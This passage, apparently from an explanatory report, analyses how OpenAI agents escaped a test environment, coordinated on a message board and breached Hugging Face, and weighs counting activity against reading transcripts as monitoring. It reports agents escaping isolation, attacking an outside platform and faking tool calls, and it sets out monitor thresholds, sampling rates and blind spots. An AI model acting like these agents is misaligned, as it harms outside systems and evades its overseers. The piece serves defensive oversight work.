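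The timeline lists about 17,600 actions by the attackers: 3,779 on 9 July, 1,135 on 10 July, 7,677 on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. Investigators rebuilt these actions from the agents' logs on an outside machine and then matched them with Hugging Face's own logs, according to the company's summary, quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The counts did not come from Hugging Face's monitors, and some of the actions never touched Hugging Face.

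Even if they all had, the busiest day would have brought only about five actions a minute. The library's catalogue gets 600 requests a minute on an ordinary morning, and a platform as large as Hugging Face must get far more, so a threshold on its total traffic would almost certainly not have triggered an alert. Activity on the affected machines alone might have crossed a threshold, but no source gives their normal level.

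### Counting messages or reading them

Counting activity is cheap compared with analysing transcripts. Wijk and colleagues spent about $400,000 on AI services to analyse some 1,300 transcripts, or roughly $300 each, though a routine check would cost far less. A company may also lack the capacity to read everything. The News' *How did OpenAI miss its own agent going rogue?* relays a Reuters report in which people familiar with OpenAI's testing said that the tests sometimes produced more data than the monitoring could handle. OpenAI said the report contained "several inaccuracies".

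Counting messages also works without anyone deciding beforehand what harmful ones look like, and it keeps their contents private. Reading them can fail in several ways. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained tool calls that agents had faked, all apparently small tests. The AI agents that helped with the analysis often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. When Hugging Face sent its logs to commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked the requests, so it had to use a model on its own computers.

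The argument for reading agents' messages is that harm can begin with a single message, as the board did. According to *OpenAI*, a Diario TI article on an account the company published on 29 October, OpenAI had no monitors for misaligned behaviour (actions it doesn't want from its models) running during the July evaluation. It later replayed the agents' recorded behaviour through its current monitors, which examine what agents write and do. In the replay, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before the breach at Hugging Face. OpenAI expanded these monitors after the incident, so the replay resembles testing a model on its training data, and no outsider has published a check of it. Better evidence comes from a new case in September, when a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have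 been isolated and the monitors caught it within 15 minutes.

OpenAI's system starts with a filter that takes little compute, then sends a random 5% of what the filter passes to a closer reading. An operator who relies on activity counts could similarly read the logs of a random 5% of agents. The July board had over 50 users within a few hours, and such a sample would have had a 92% chance of including at least one of the first 50, though it would miss an agent acting alone 95% of the time.

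Whoever reads the agents' messages also needs to know what to do about them. OpenAI's responders found a message board on 27 June and let the evaluation continue. Agents that are supposed to be isolated should send each other no messages, so the rule can be that any message between them pauses the run until somebody has investigated.
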